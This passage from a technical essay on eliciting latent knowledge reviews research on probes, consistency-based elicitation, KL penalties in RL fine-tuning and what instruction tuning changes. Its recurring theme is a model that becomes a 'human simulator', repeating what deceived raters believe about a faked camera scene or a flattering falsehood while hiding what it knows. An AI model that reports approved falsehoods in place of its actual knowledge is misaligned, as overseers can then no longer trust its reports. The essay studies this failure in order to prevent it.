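Christiano warned that gradient descent could also produce agreement by simplifying the world model until every question has a simple answer. One remedy is to treat the translating head as fixed when computing the gradient of $C$, though Hubinger recounts in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* that Christiano felt "very uneasy" about the situation. Training could also make the heads agree by making one a copy of the other. Even if the second step cannot alter the translating head, it could build a copy of that head inside the world model for the simulating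 head to use.

Hubinger found further problems:

- **Bit-splitting.** The calculation assumes that dividing the weights between the two steps costs nothing. Under a squared penalty, however, spreading a computation over more weights makes it cheaper. One weight of 2 costs 4, while two weights of 1 cost 2 together. A penalty on absolute values would remove this effect.
- **Composition.** The network can use the second step's condition to save bits elsewhere, for instance by also requiring the world model to be free of contradictions. If this requirement already determines part of how people use language, agreement between the heads saves fewer bits, and the translator may not recover its full cost.
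- **Dataset conditioning.** The condition could instead require the world model to predict one part of each training input from another. This might determine most of the world model, including language, and leave almost nothing to repay the translator. Hubinger thought this was probably the most damaging problem for the original scheme.
- **Event avoidance.** Training could alter the model of people so that they never let some complicated event happen, such as a person living for a million years. The network then doesn't need to represent what people would do in that case.
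- **Rocks for brains.** To prevent dataset conditioning, Hubinger tried requiring agreement on every possible input, except where a person could not be expected to understand the question. If the modelled people understand nothing, the exception always applies and the heads never have to agree.

Hubinger suggested fixing the last problem by requiring agreement on basic facts, defined without reference to a model of people. He had no satisfactory solution to bit-splitting.

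Freezing the predictor would prevent training from simplifying its model of the world or the people in it. But it would also remove the benefit of the two-headed scheme, which depends on the model of people being unfinished when training chooses the heads. A base model has already learned how people answer questions, so adding two heads during post-training would save no bits. The two-headed scheme therefore conflicts with the arguments for the specificity penalty and the correlation test, which need a frozen predictor. ARC's counterexamples apply whether or not the predictor is frozen, because a reporter can still memorize the predictor or fake correlations.

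### Contrast-consistent search on a frozen network

An early experiment used consistency in the setting that suits it best. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a probe on a frozen language model without any labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into two texts, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". They subtract the average activation of each group, so that the probe cannot simply detect the last word, and train the probe $p$ to minimize

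$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. The second penalizes a probe that answers 0.5 to everything. That probe has a loss of 0.25, while one that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.05. The loss doesn't indicate which group of answers is true, so the researchers reported whichever assignment was more accurate.

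The probes' accuracy averaged 71.2 percent over ten datasets and five models, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7 percent for probes trained with labels. The researchers also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This did not mislead most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1 to 83.8 percent.

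However, many properties besides truth have this consistency. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe for any yes-or-no property of a question can reach the lowest possible loss. If $h$ is 1 when the question has the property and 0 when it doesn't, the probe can set $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$, which makes both loss terms zero. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, but their experiments produced several. When they added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to film reviews, many of the probes perfectly separated the two words, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

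Farquhar and colleagues also note that a standard method with no consistency loss, which finds the direction in which the paired activations vary most, does about 97 to 98 percent as well as CCS. Much of CCS's original success may therefore have come from comparing "Yes" and "No" versions of the same text, and little from the consistency loss.

### Training the network on labels that fit together

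Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, used a stronger form of consistency to train the model itself. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of true-or-false labels in which the model can predict each label from all the others. For a set $D$ of examples $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, the score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus \{(x_i,y_i)\}\big) - I(D),$$

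where $I(D)$ now counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both marked true. Without this term, the search can settle on giving every example the same label.

The search starts with about eight random labels. It then picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most probable in view of the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally even if it falls. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the base model on the finished labels. They trained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B for the mathematics task, and rank-16 adapters on the 70B model for the other two:

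| Task | CCS probe | ICM | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school mathematics problem correct? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer true? (TruthfulQA, on common misconceptions) | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human label each) |

These results don't show that consistency works as a penalty during whole-network training. The base model's weights stay fixed while the search chooses the labels, and fine-tuning starts only after the labels are final, so training cannot make the labels look more coherent by changing the model that scores them.

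For larger datasets, Wen and colleagues used a variant without this protection. They fine-tuned copies of the model on most of the labels, used the copies to relabel the rest, trained the model on the new labels and repeated the process. They used this variant to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. Another production reward model scored the responses, so the result shows how highly that model rated them, which may differ from how good they were.

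Follow-up experiments suggest that relabelling during training can be risky. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler methods that also let the model label its own training data. With about 2,000 examples, their best method recovered 91 to 99 percent of the improvement that correct labels would have given. With about 30,000, some runs that generated new labels between training steps collapsed to 50 to 55 percent accuracy within one or two passes through the data. Fixing the labels in advance prevented the collapse, though in one comparison on small datasets it worked considerably worse than relabelling. Consistency can therefore survive whole-network training, but it is more dependable when a frozen model chooses the labels beforehand.

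Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the helpfulness task, label accuracy rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had finished 256 examples. They also found a leak in the TruthfulQA experiment. Its consistency check groups answers by their correct labels, so one obviously false answer can reveal the labels of others.

### Why a coherent set of answers can be false

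Wen and colleagues built a task on which they expected their method, ICM, to fail. They counted a poem as better if it mentioned the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because it can find only patterns that the base model already treats as natural.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, give a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers as its joint log-probability,

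$$\chi = \sum_i \log_2 P(a_i \mid s_i,\, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}),$$

where $a_i$ is the answer to question $s_i$, and the earlier questions are also part of the context. They prove that maximizing coherence is equivalent to penalizing description length, with the pre-trained model supplying the prior. The method succeeds when this prior is close to the process that generates the correct answers. But a language model's prior comes mostly from what people write, and people can be wrong.

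Suppose a thief has stolen the diamond and made the camera show a perfect fake picture of it still in place. We ask whether the diamond is there, whether anyone tampered with the camera, and whether the thief left with anything. A guard deceived by the picture would answer yes, no and no, but the true answers are no, yes and yes. Both sets of answers are consistent, and within each set every answer makes the others more probable. If the base model gives the guard's set a probability of 1 in 8 and the true set 1 in 64, the guard's set is more coherent by three bits.

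Base models don't always favour what people believe. ICM's score on TruthfulQA is evidence of this, though the leak weakens it. In another task, the model had to tell which of two blog posts was by a man, and ICM reached about 80 percent accuracy, while human annotators reached 60 percent. But neither task resembles a deception that nobody has noticed, because other writers had corrected many of the misconceptions in TruthfulQA, and the base model could learn how men's writing differs from women's from a great deal of text.

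Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when something other than truth stands out. They used prompts and probes, including CCS, on frozen base models and did not test fine-tuning. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two mathematics solutions at random, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly all the methods gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Combining several probes, or adding supervision on easy questions, only partly helped.

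Training the whole network could strengthen such a preference. If the model first labels its data with the guard's answers and then trains on them, those answers become more probable. In the next round of labelling, the guard's set might have a probability of one in four, and its lead over the true answers would be at least four bits.

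## The penalty used in practice: staying close to the base model's outputs

Developers who train a whole network by reinforcement learning often add a regularizer called the KL penalty, which isn't one of ARC's five. It depends only on the probabilities the model gives to its possible outputs.

### The objective and its optimum

Write $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a fixed reference model gives to answer $y$ when the question is $x$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the same probability in the model under training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

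$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The KL divergence is zero when the trained model and the reference model assign the same probability to every answer, and positive otherwise. It is large when the trained model often gives an answer that the reference model rarely gives. If the trained model always gives the same answer, the divergence is $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ of that answer. With natural logarithms, this is 0.22 if the reference probability is 0.8 and 6.9 if it is one in a thousand.

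With a reward $r(x,y)$ for each answer, training maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. To find the best possible $\pi$, we can put both terms under one sum:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to one. Let $Z(x)$ be its actual total over all answers, and divide by it to get

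$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The objective is then $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Training can't change $Z(x)$, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. Under $\pi^*$, each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose a question has only two possible answers, a common false belief with a reference probability of 0.8 and the truth with 0.2. With $\beta = 0.5$, the optimum is:

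| Reward | Falsehood | Truth | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for both | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Higher by 1 for the truth | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Higher by 1 for the falsehood | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

A reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of the better-rewarded answer by $e^2$, or about 7.4, whether that answer is true or false. But the true answer starts at odds of one to four, so it needs an advantage of more than $0.5 \ln 4 \approx 0.69$ to become the likelier one. If raters can't tell which answer is right and reward both equally, the optimum is the reference distribution for every positive $\beta$.

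### What the Bayesian reading says about raters

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this formula as an application of Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and $\pi^*$ as the posterior. Without the penalty, the best policy would put all its probability on the outputs with the highest reward. They call this distribution collapse, and note that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly.

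If $\beta = 1$ and the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a rater approves of an answer, then $e^r$ is that probability, and $\pi^*$ is the reference model's distribution over answers, given that the rater approves. This is a correct inference about which answers are approved, not which are true. Suppose the reference model gives the falsehood a probability of 0.8 and the truth 0.2, and the rater approves of the falsehood 90 percent of the time and of the truth 30 percent of the time. The two weights are then $0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.72$ and $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$, and the falsehood ends up with a probability of 0.92.

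Korbak and colleagues also distinguish between defining the wrong target distribution and failing to reach the right one in training. The first failure alone can produce a human simulator, because people shape both the prior and the evidence. In that case, better optimization would only bring the model closer to the wrong target.

### A charge for unusual answers

The penalty depends only on output probabilities, so two networks with the same probabilities get the same penalty, however they compute them. If a direct translator and a human simulator give the same probabilities on every training question, the KL penalty on those questions can't distinguish between them.

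The two reporters do differ on the hard questions. Unlike the question-answering loss, the KL penalty needs no labels, so a developer can apply it to questions nobody can answer, but it then favours whichever reporter is closer to the reference model. Suppose a thief has faked the camera picture, and the reference model, like the deceived guard, gives "the diamond is safe" a probability of 0.99. A simulator that always gives this answer has a divergence of 0.01 from the reference model, while a translator that always gives the true answer has a divergence of 4.6.

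How often this happens depends on which model serves as the reference. It can be the base model, but in the classic recipe it is the instruction-tuned model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used this recipe for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They hired about 40 contractors and first tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. The KL penalty then kept the model close to this tuned version. Contractors can demonstrate only answers that they know or can look up, so on questions beyond them, the demonstrations do little to train the reference model to give anything but a plausible human answer.

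However, the penalty can also preserve a true answer when raters prefer a false one. Suppose the reference model gives a true answer a probability of 0.99 and a flattering falsehood 0.01, and raters' preferences make the reward for the falsehood higher by 1. The falsehood's probability rises only to 0.07 with $\beta = 0.5$, but to more than 0.99 with $\beta = 0.1$. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty for much the same reason, to stop the model from over-optimizing an imperfect reward model.

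A commenter on the post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* gives a more general defence. The commenter argues that staying close to the base model is a principled choice if that model is good at predicting the world, because the feedback then just extracts a particular conditioned distribution from it. But a base model predicts text, including text like the deceived guard's log, so staying close to it doesn't ensure that the reporter tells the truth.

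Developers can also change the reference distribution, for example by adding a prompt that says the writer has inspected the vault and found out what happened. This might raise the probability of the truth from 0.2 to 0.9. Training would then leave it at 0.9 if the truth and the falsehood earned equal rewards, and would lower it only to 0.55 even if the falsehood's reward were higher by 1. Only the reference model has to be given the prompt, so the trained model could learn to answer this way without it.

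An earlier tuning stage could have the same effect. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, without any instruction to be truthful. The exception was the smallest version, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. This comparison covers all of post-training, so we can't tell from it how much the reference model contributed.

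This reply seems right for questions that some writers or demonstrators can answer, including those about the misconceptions in TruthfulQA. It is much weaker for a theft that nobody has noticed. When prompted, the base model could write what it has worked out about the diamond or what an inspector would probably report, and a developer who doesn't know where the diamond is can't check which it does. The KL penalty therefore favours whichever reporter the reference model already resembles on the questions where developers apply the penalty.

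Staying close to an imitator of trusted people also doesn't guarantee staying close to those people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a good imitator in an unfamiliar situation has to give some probability to actions those people would never take, and that reinforcement learning can make these actions more likely while incurring only a small penalty.

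### Keeping the predictor by training on text

A KL penalty on questions does little to ensure that the network still predicts other text well, as ARC's condition on unquestioned performance requires. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, make a similar point about models that learn several tasks in turn. The usual penalty compares the models on prompts from the new task, but forgetting is a change in behaviour on the old ones. They prove that a model's average reward on an old task can fall by at most

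$$B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar D},$$

where $B$ is the range of the reward, $H$ the maximum length of a response in tokens, and $\bar D$ the average divergence per token of the new model from the old one, measured on the old task's prompts and the old model's responses. With rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of up to 100 tokens, an average divergence of 0.0002 limits the loss to 0.1. The same divergence on new prompts would guarantee nothing about the old task.

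The most direct way to keep the predictor is to go on training it to predict. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues added the pre-training objective to the reinforcement-learning one:

$$J(\pi) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pre-training text}}[\log\pi(x)].$$

Reinforcement learning without this term had made the model worse than GPT-3 at several tasks, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. Mixing in pre-training text reduced these declines on all the datasets and barely changed how much the labellers liked the responses. The model then scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations, but it still scored lower on translation and on two reading tests. Raising $\beta$ instead worked less well. It lowered the reward a lot and never fully restored performance on the two reading tests. Using GPT-3 itself as the reference model gave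 similar results.

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) gives a simplified theory of why old data help supervised tuning. It treats the model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. At the optimum of supervised training, the old behaviour's share of the mixture equals the fraction $\lambda$ of the training data that is old, so training on new data alone leaves no old behaviour.

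For ELK, mixing in pre-training text can preserve both the knowledge a translator would need and the model of people a simulator would use. But the added term doesn't encourage the network to answer questions using that knowledge rather than its model of people.

### Staying close without a penalty

Reinforcement learning tends to stay near the starting model even when $\beta$ is zero. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either supervised training or reinforcement learning with a reward for success and no KL penalty. When the two methods did equally well on the new task, reinforcement learning usually preserved much more of the model's performance on unrelated tests.

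To find out why, they built a small example. A network first learned to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it only to tell even digits from odd ones, counting any label of the right parity as correct, so an image of a 4 could be labeled 8. Many different output distributions were therefore fully correct. The KL divergence from the original network on the digits predicted almost perfectly how much the network forgot about clothing ($R^2 = 0.96$), while measures of distance in the weights did much worse (0.34 to 0.58). In the language models the fit was weaker, at 0.71. This divergence is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, the reverse of the one in the usual penalty, though the usual one predicted forgetting in the small network nearly as well.

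Their explanation is that reinforcement learning is *on-policy*, meaning it trains on answers the current model generates, so it mostly reweights answers the model was already likely to give. Supervised training can pull the model towards someone else's answers, even ones it was very unlikely to give. When they chose supervised labels that were correct and as close as possible to the original network's outputs, supervised training caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

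Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy closest to the starting model among those that always pass. Suppose a model starts with probabilities of 0.6 for the false belief, 0.15 for the truth and 0.25 for nonsense, and raters reject only the nonsense. The closest policy that always passes drops the nonsense and keeps the other two in the same ratio, at 0.8 and 0.2. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a model that chooses a strategy before it answers. In that analysis, training without a KL penalty collapses to the valid strategies that were most likely at the start, which could remove the truth altogether. The two analyses make different assumptions, but in both, the truth does not become more likely relative to the false belief when raters accept both.

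Evidence from larger models supports the importance of on-policy data, though not every part of this account. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 3.1 8B on general-knowledge questions. Supervised training raised accuracy on those questions by 11.1 points but lowered average accuracy on other tasks by 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the questions by 14.6 points and left accuracy on other tasks almost unchanged. Removing the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on instruction following. Models also forgot little under supervised training if they generated new training answers at the start of each pass through the data. The link between KL divergence and forgetting did not always hold.

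Models can still forget during reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues trained models that process images and text on five recent reasoning tasks in sequence and found substantial forgetting, which the standard KL penalty didn't prevent. The penalty also made the new tasks harder to learn. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) show that forgetting can occur even on a fixed set of problems, because the model's own progress changes which answers it trains on. They collected successful answers from reinforcement-learning runs and used them for supervised training, either in their original order or shuffled. In a coding experiment with a small Llama model, the average success rate on a problem ended 12.4 points below its earlier best with the original order and 4.3 points below with the shuffled one. The model trained in the original order was also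 less likely to solve a problem at least once in 64 attempts (71.2 versus 77.6 percent). Such forgetting would be serious for a true answer the model rarely gives, since reinforcement learning can't reward an answer the model has stopped producing.

### How far current recipes keep the penalty

Published recipes from 2025 and 2026 differ on whether to include a KL penalty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an objective for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, that includes one. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model to help with peer review, uses a coefficient of 0.1 to prevent over-optimization. But *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) lists DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero among successful reasoning recipes that omit the penalty. These recipes rely on clipping, which limits how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability. It is still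 unknown whether clipping alone can keep a model's rarer answers from disappearing.

Developers give practical reasons for dropping the term. Mistral removed it for its reasoning models because, according to *Magistral* (2025), the model moved far from the reference anyway and keeping the reference in memory wasn't worth the computation. *Aryabhata 2*, a 2026 model for science and mathematics, was trained without it because both models would not fit on two processors. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) sets $\beta$ to zero on the grounds that this can improve performance. Most of these recipes use problems with checkable answers, where developers may worry less about over-optimizing a reward model.

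The explicit penalty term may also matter less than one would expect from the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that training with it often gives much the same result as training without it and stopping once the model's outputs have moved a certain distance from the base model's. In the experiments it cites, models trained with the penalty scored higher on the imperfect reward model at the same distance, but no higher on the true reward.

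Other recipes keep the penalty but update the reference model during training. If each round reaches its optimum and the next round starts from there with the same rewards, the exponents add. Two rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ are then equivalent to one at $\beta = 0.25$, and a reward advantage of 1 for the truth raises its probability from 0.2 to 0.93. The same advantage for the falsehood raises its probability from 0.8 to more than 0.99, and equal rewards leave both probabilities unchanged.

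Even when developers keep the penalty, it can be very weak. Morris and colleagues used no penalty when training on GSM8K and a coefficient of 0.001 when training on harder mathematics. If the reference model assigns a true answer a probability of one in a billion, the penalty for always giving that answer is only about 0.02 at this coefficient, too small to outweigh a reward of 1. But training can reward the answer only if the model produces it, and with a few samples per question it almost certainly never will.

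## What instruction tuning changes: format, access to knowledge, and knowledge itself

Whether a penalty on the update helps or hurts depends on what the update has to do. Keeping the trained model close to the base model is harmless if tuning only has to change the wording of answers. It could get in the way if tuning has to connect questions with knowledge that the base model never puts into words. Four accounts of what tuning does lead to different expectations:

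| Account | What tuning changes | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Format | The style and layout of responses | A few examples are enough, and most word choices stay the same |
| Selection | Which speaker the model imitates | The base model already represents that speaker, and training on one habit brings related traits with it |
| Access | The route from a stored fact to an answer | Questions fail before tuning and succeed afterwards, with no new facts in the data |
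| Knowledge | The stored facts themselves | New facts become available, or old ones disappear however we ask for them |

These accounts are compatible, and a real tuning run probably does some of each. But they differ on where the reporter comes from. If tuning mainly changes the format or selects a speaker, then the base model already contained whatever now answers our questions. If tuning connects stored facts to answers, it builds at least part of the reporter. If it changes the facts, it alters the predictor too, and the assistant may no longer have the knowledge we wanted it to report.

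### A thousand examples

The format account is best known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed and tested. It holds that a model learns almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that later training teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people.

"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" describes fine-tuning Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on only 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. Three quarters of the examples came from websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest in a uniform style. On 300 test prompts, people rated the model's response as equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, Google's Bard's in 58 percent, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65 percent. The researchers also examined 50 responses more closely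 and judged that 44 met the requirements of the prompt, including 25 that were excellent. Experiments on a smaller model suggested that varied prompts and good responses mattered more than the number of examples.

This is indirect evidence. A thousand examples could teach something besides style, and people still preferred GPT-4's response 57 percent of the time. The raters also chose the response they liked better, so their choices are weak evidence of whether the model reported what it knew.

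Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, found something similar in an older kind of instruction tuning, where a model learns many language tasks from written definitions and examples. They tuned some models on definitions stripped of everything except information about the possible outputs, and others on examples with wrong answers. Both did about as well as models tuned on the original data. With little training data, normally tuned models got 43 percent of answers exactly right on classification tasks, and a random baseline got 42.6 percent. Much of the benefit in that setting may have come from learning what an answer should look like.

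### Most words stay the same

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, looked for more direct evidence by comparing assistants with their base models token by token. An assistant answered a question by always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the assistant had chosen.

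Across 1,000 questions, the assistant's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. The tokens outside the top three were mostly words like "Thank", "However" and "sorry". In one example, after the polite opening, the base model produced the answer "Chihuahua" and the facts about the dog's size on its own. The two models also differed less as the answer went on.

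Lin and colleagues then turned base models into assistants without any fine-tuning, by putting a general instruction and three sample answers in an assistant's style before each question. With this prompt, strong base models matched or beat tuned versions such as Mistral-7b-Instruct and Llama-2-70b-chat on a varied set of 1,000 instructions.

This is good evidence for the format account on everyday questions, but weaker evidence about honesty, because the count gives every token the same weight. Suppose we ask whether the diamond is still in the vault, and the base model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.3. An assistant that answers "No, a thief has taken it" departs from the base model's first choice at the first word, which decides whether the answer is true. After that word, the base model may well continue in the same way, so the two models could agree at 98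 percent of positions in a 50-token answer. Lin and colleagues would also count the "No" as a marginal difference rather than a real shift, because it was the base model's second choice.

### Following instructions without instruction tuning

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) deleted the instructions from the LIMA examples and trained base models on the responses alone, so the data no longer paired requests with responses. In automated comparisons, the resulting Llama-2-7B model still beat a normally tuned one 43.3 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean they were equally good. The base model won only 2.4 percent of its comparisons. Results were almost the same for OLMo-7B, whose developers had not deliberately included instruction data in its pre-training.

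The probable explanation is that base models already match requests with suitable responses. Given an instruction, the base version of Llama-2-7B assigned a higher probability to the right response than to a response written for another instruction 80.4 percent of the time, and the tuned version did so 77.4 percent of the time. Other kinds of text, such as another question, are more probable still, so a base model doesn't normally write the right response. Training on responses makes responses in general more probable, and the model then produces the one that fits the request.

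Training on a single narrow task also produced some instruction following. A Llama model fine-tuned only to write poems from their titles still wrote recipes and biographies when asked, and won 22.9 percent of its comparisons with the normally tuned model. Training on school mathematics gave a win rate of 23.7 percent, but training on chess games gave 2.1 percent, no better than the base model. The poetry model wrote poems mainly when the request resembled its training data. These results count against a simple version of the format account, in which the model learns one format and applies it to everything.

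Finally, Hewitt and colleagues left the network alone and multiplied its output probabilities by those of a tiny hand-written model:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;\propto\; p_{\text{base}}(x_t \mid x_{<t})\; p_{\text{rules}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The hand-written model's three rules gradually raise the probability of ending the response, discourage repetition, and change the probabilities of 15 tokens, including "I" and "should", by fixed amounts. The combination won 24.4 percent of its comparisons.

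The rules contain no facts and no information about how answers relate to questions, so the system's ability to answer questions must already have been in the base model. A rough reporter can therefore exist before any annotator has approved an answer. But because this reporter comes from predicting what people write, it is probably closer to a human simulator than to a direct translator.

### What good style leaves out

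Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that researchers had mostly tested the hypothesis on chat, where style counts for a lot. They tuned Llama and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to $D^{1/b}$, where $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant, and did not level off after a small sample.

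In one comparison, the model whose style was preferred was much less accurate. Researchers tuned one copy of Llama-3 8B on 1,000 LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7 percent of the test problems and the mathematics model 46.5 percent. But when GPT-4o compared their responses, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4 percent of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24 percent of the time. A judge that rewards style this strongly could also reward a human simulator for sounding right.

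Raghavendra and colleagues sorted the models' mistakes by type and found that formatting errors mostly stopped falling after about 100 examples, while reasoning and arithmetic errors continued to fall. So the format account describes the first hundred examples well but doesn't explain the later improvement. The model could be acquiring a new ability or learning to use an old one more reliably, and we can't determine which from accuracy alone.

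They also tested whether tuning can add facts. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when the pre-training data for Llama-3 8B ended, and wrote two questions about each. The direct question might ask who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the harder one who that singer's father is. They compared the base model with a version that they had tuned to answer multi-step questions about older facts:

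| Percentage of questions answered correctly | Base model | Tuned on older questions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions, before learning the events | 8 | 32 |
| Harder questions, before learning the events | 12 | 27 |
| Direct questions, after training on the events | 65 | 81 |
| Harder questions, after training on the events | 37 | 55 |
| Direct questions, with the event in the prompt | 49 | 86 |
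| Harder questions, with the event in the prompt | 34 | 71 |

The training data on the events included the direct questions, so scores on those questions partly measure memorization. The best evidence for the knowledge account is that the tuned model improved from 27 to 55 percent on the harder questions. It had already learned how to answer such questions, so better formatting is unlikely to explain the increase.

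The rest of the table fits the access account. Tuning on older questions raised the direct score from 8 to 32 percent without adding information about the events, so the base model must have had some relevant information, or at least grounds for a good guess, that it failed to use. Even with the event in its prompt, the base model scored only 49 percent on the direct questions. A low score from a base model is therefore poor evidence that it lacks a fact. Tuning can also block access. The researchers didn't use Meta's own assistant for this experiment because its training had made it refuse questions about events after its cutoff.

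### Changing only the output layer

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of tuning is superficial. They froze everything in a Llama 2 base model except its last step, the matrix $W_b$ that turns the final internal state $f_b(x)$ into a score for each possible next token. They then trained a change $\Delta W$ to this matrix so that

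$$(W_b + \Delta W)\, f_b(x)$$

gave probabilities close to those of the chat model. The modified model can choose different words, but each new choice can use only what the frozen layers have already computed from the text so far.

| Score | Base | New output layer only | Chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School mathematics, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
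| TruthfulQA (true and informative), 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA (true and informative), 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |

The new layer also removed harmful and toxic responses as completely as full tuning did. On average, it recovered 58 percent of the gain in mathematics and 78 percent of the gain on TruthfulQA. In one arithmetic problem, the modified model set out the steps as the chat model did, but added \$204, \$160 and \$330 and got \$894 instead of \$694. Chen and colleagues attribute such mistakes to the frozen layers, which had not learned to combine earlier parts of the text as well as the chat model's layers had.

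The set-up resembles ARC's original picture because a newly trained output reads from a frozen predictor. The improvement suggests that the base model's final state often contained enough information to avoid a common misconception, even when the model would normally repeat it. Some of the improvement may come from style, because a model that learns to open with a cautious phrase will often continue with a more careful answer. The result therefore supports both the format and access accounts. The remaining gap in mathematics shows that full tuning also changes something deeper.

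A change to the last layer is shallow but can be large. The output matrix of the 7-billion-weight model has about 131 million entries, whereas Morris and colleagues improved an existing assistant's mathematics by training thirteen numbers that affect many layers.

### Where the dispute stands in 2026

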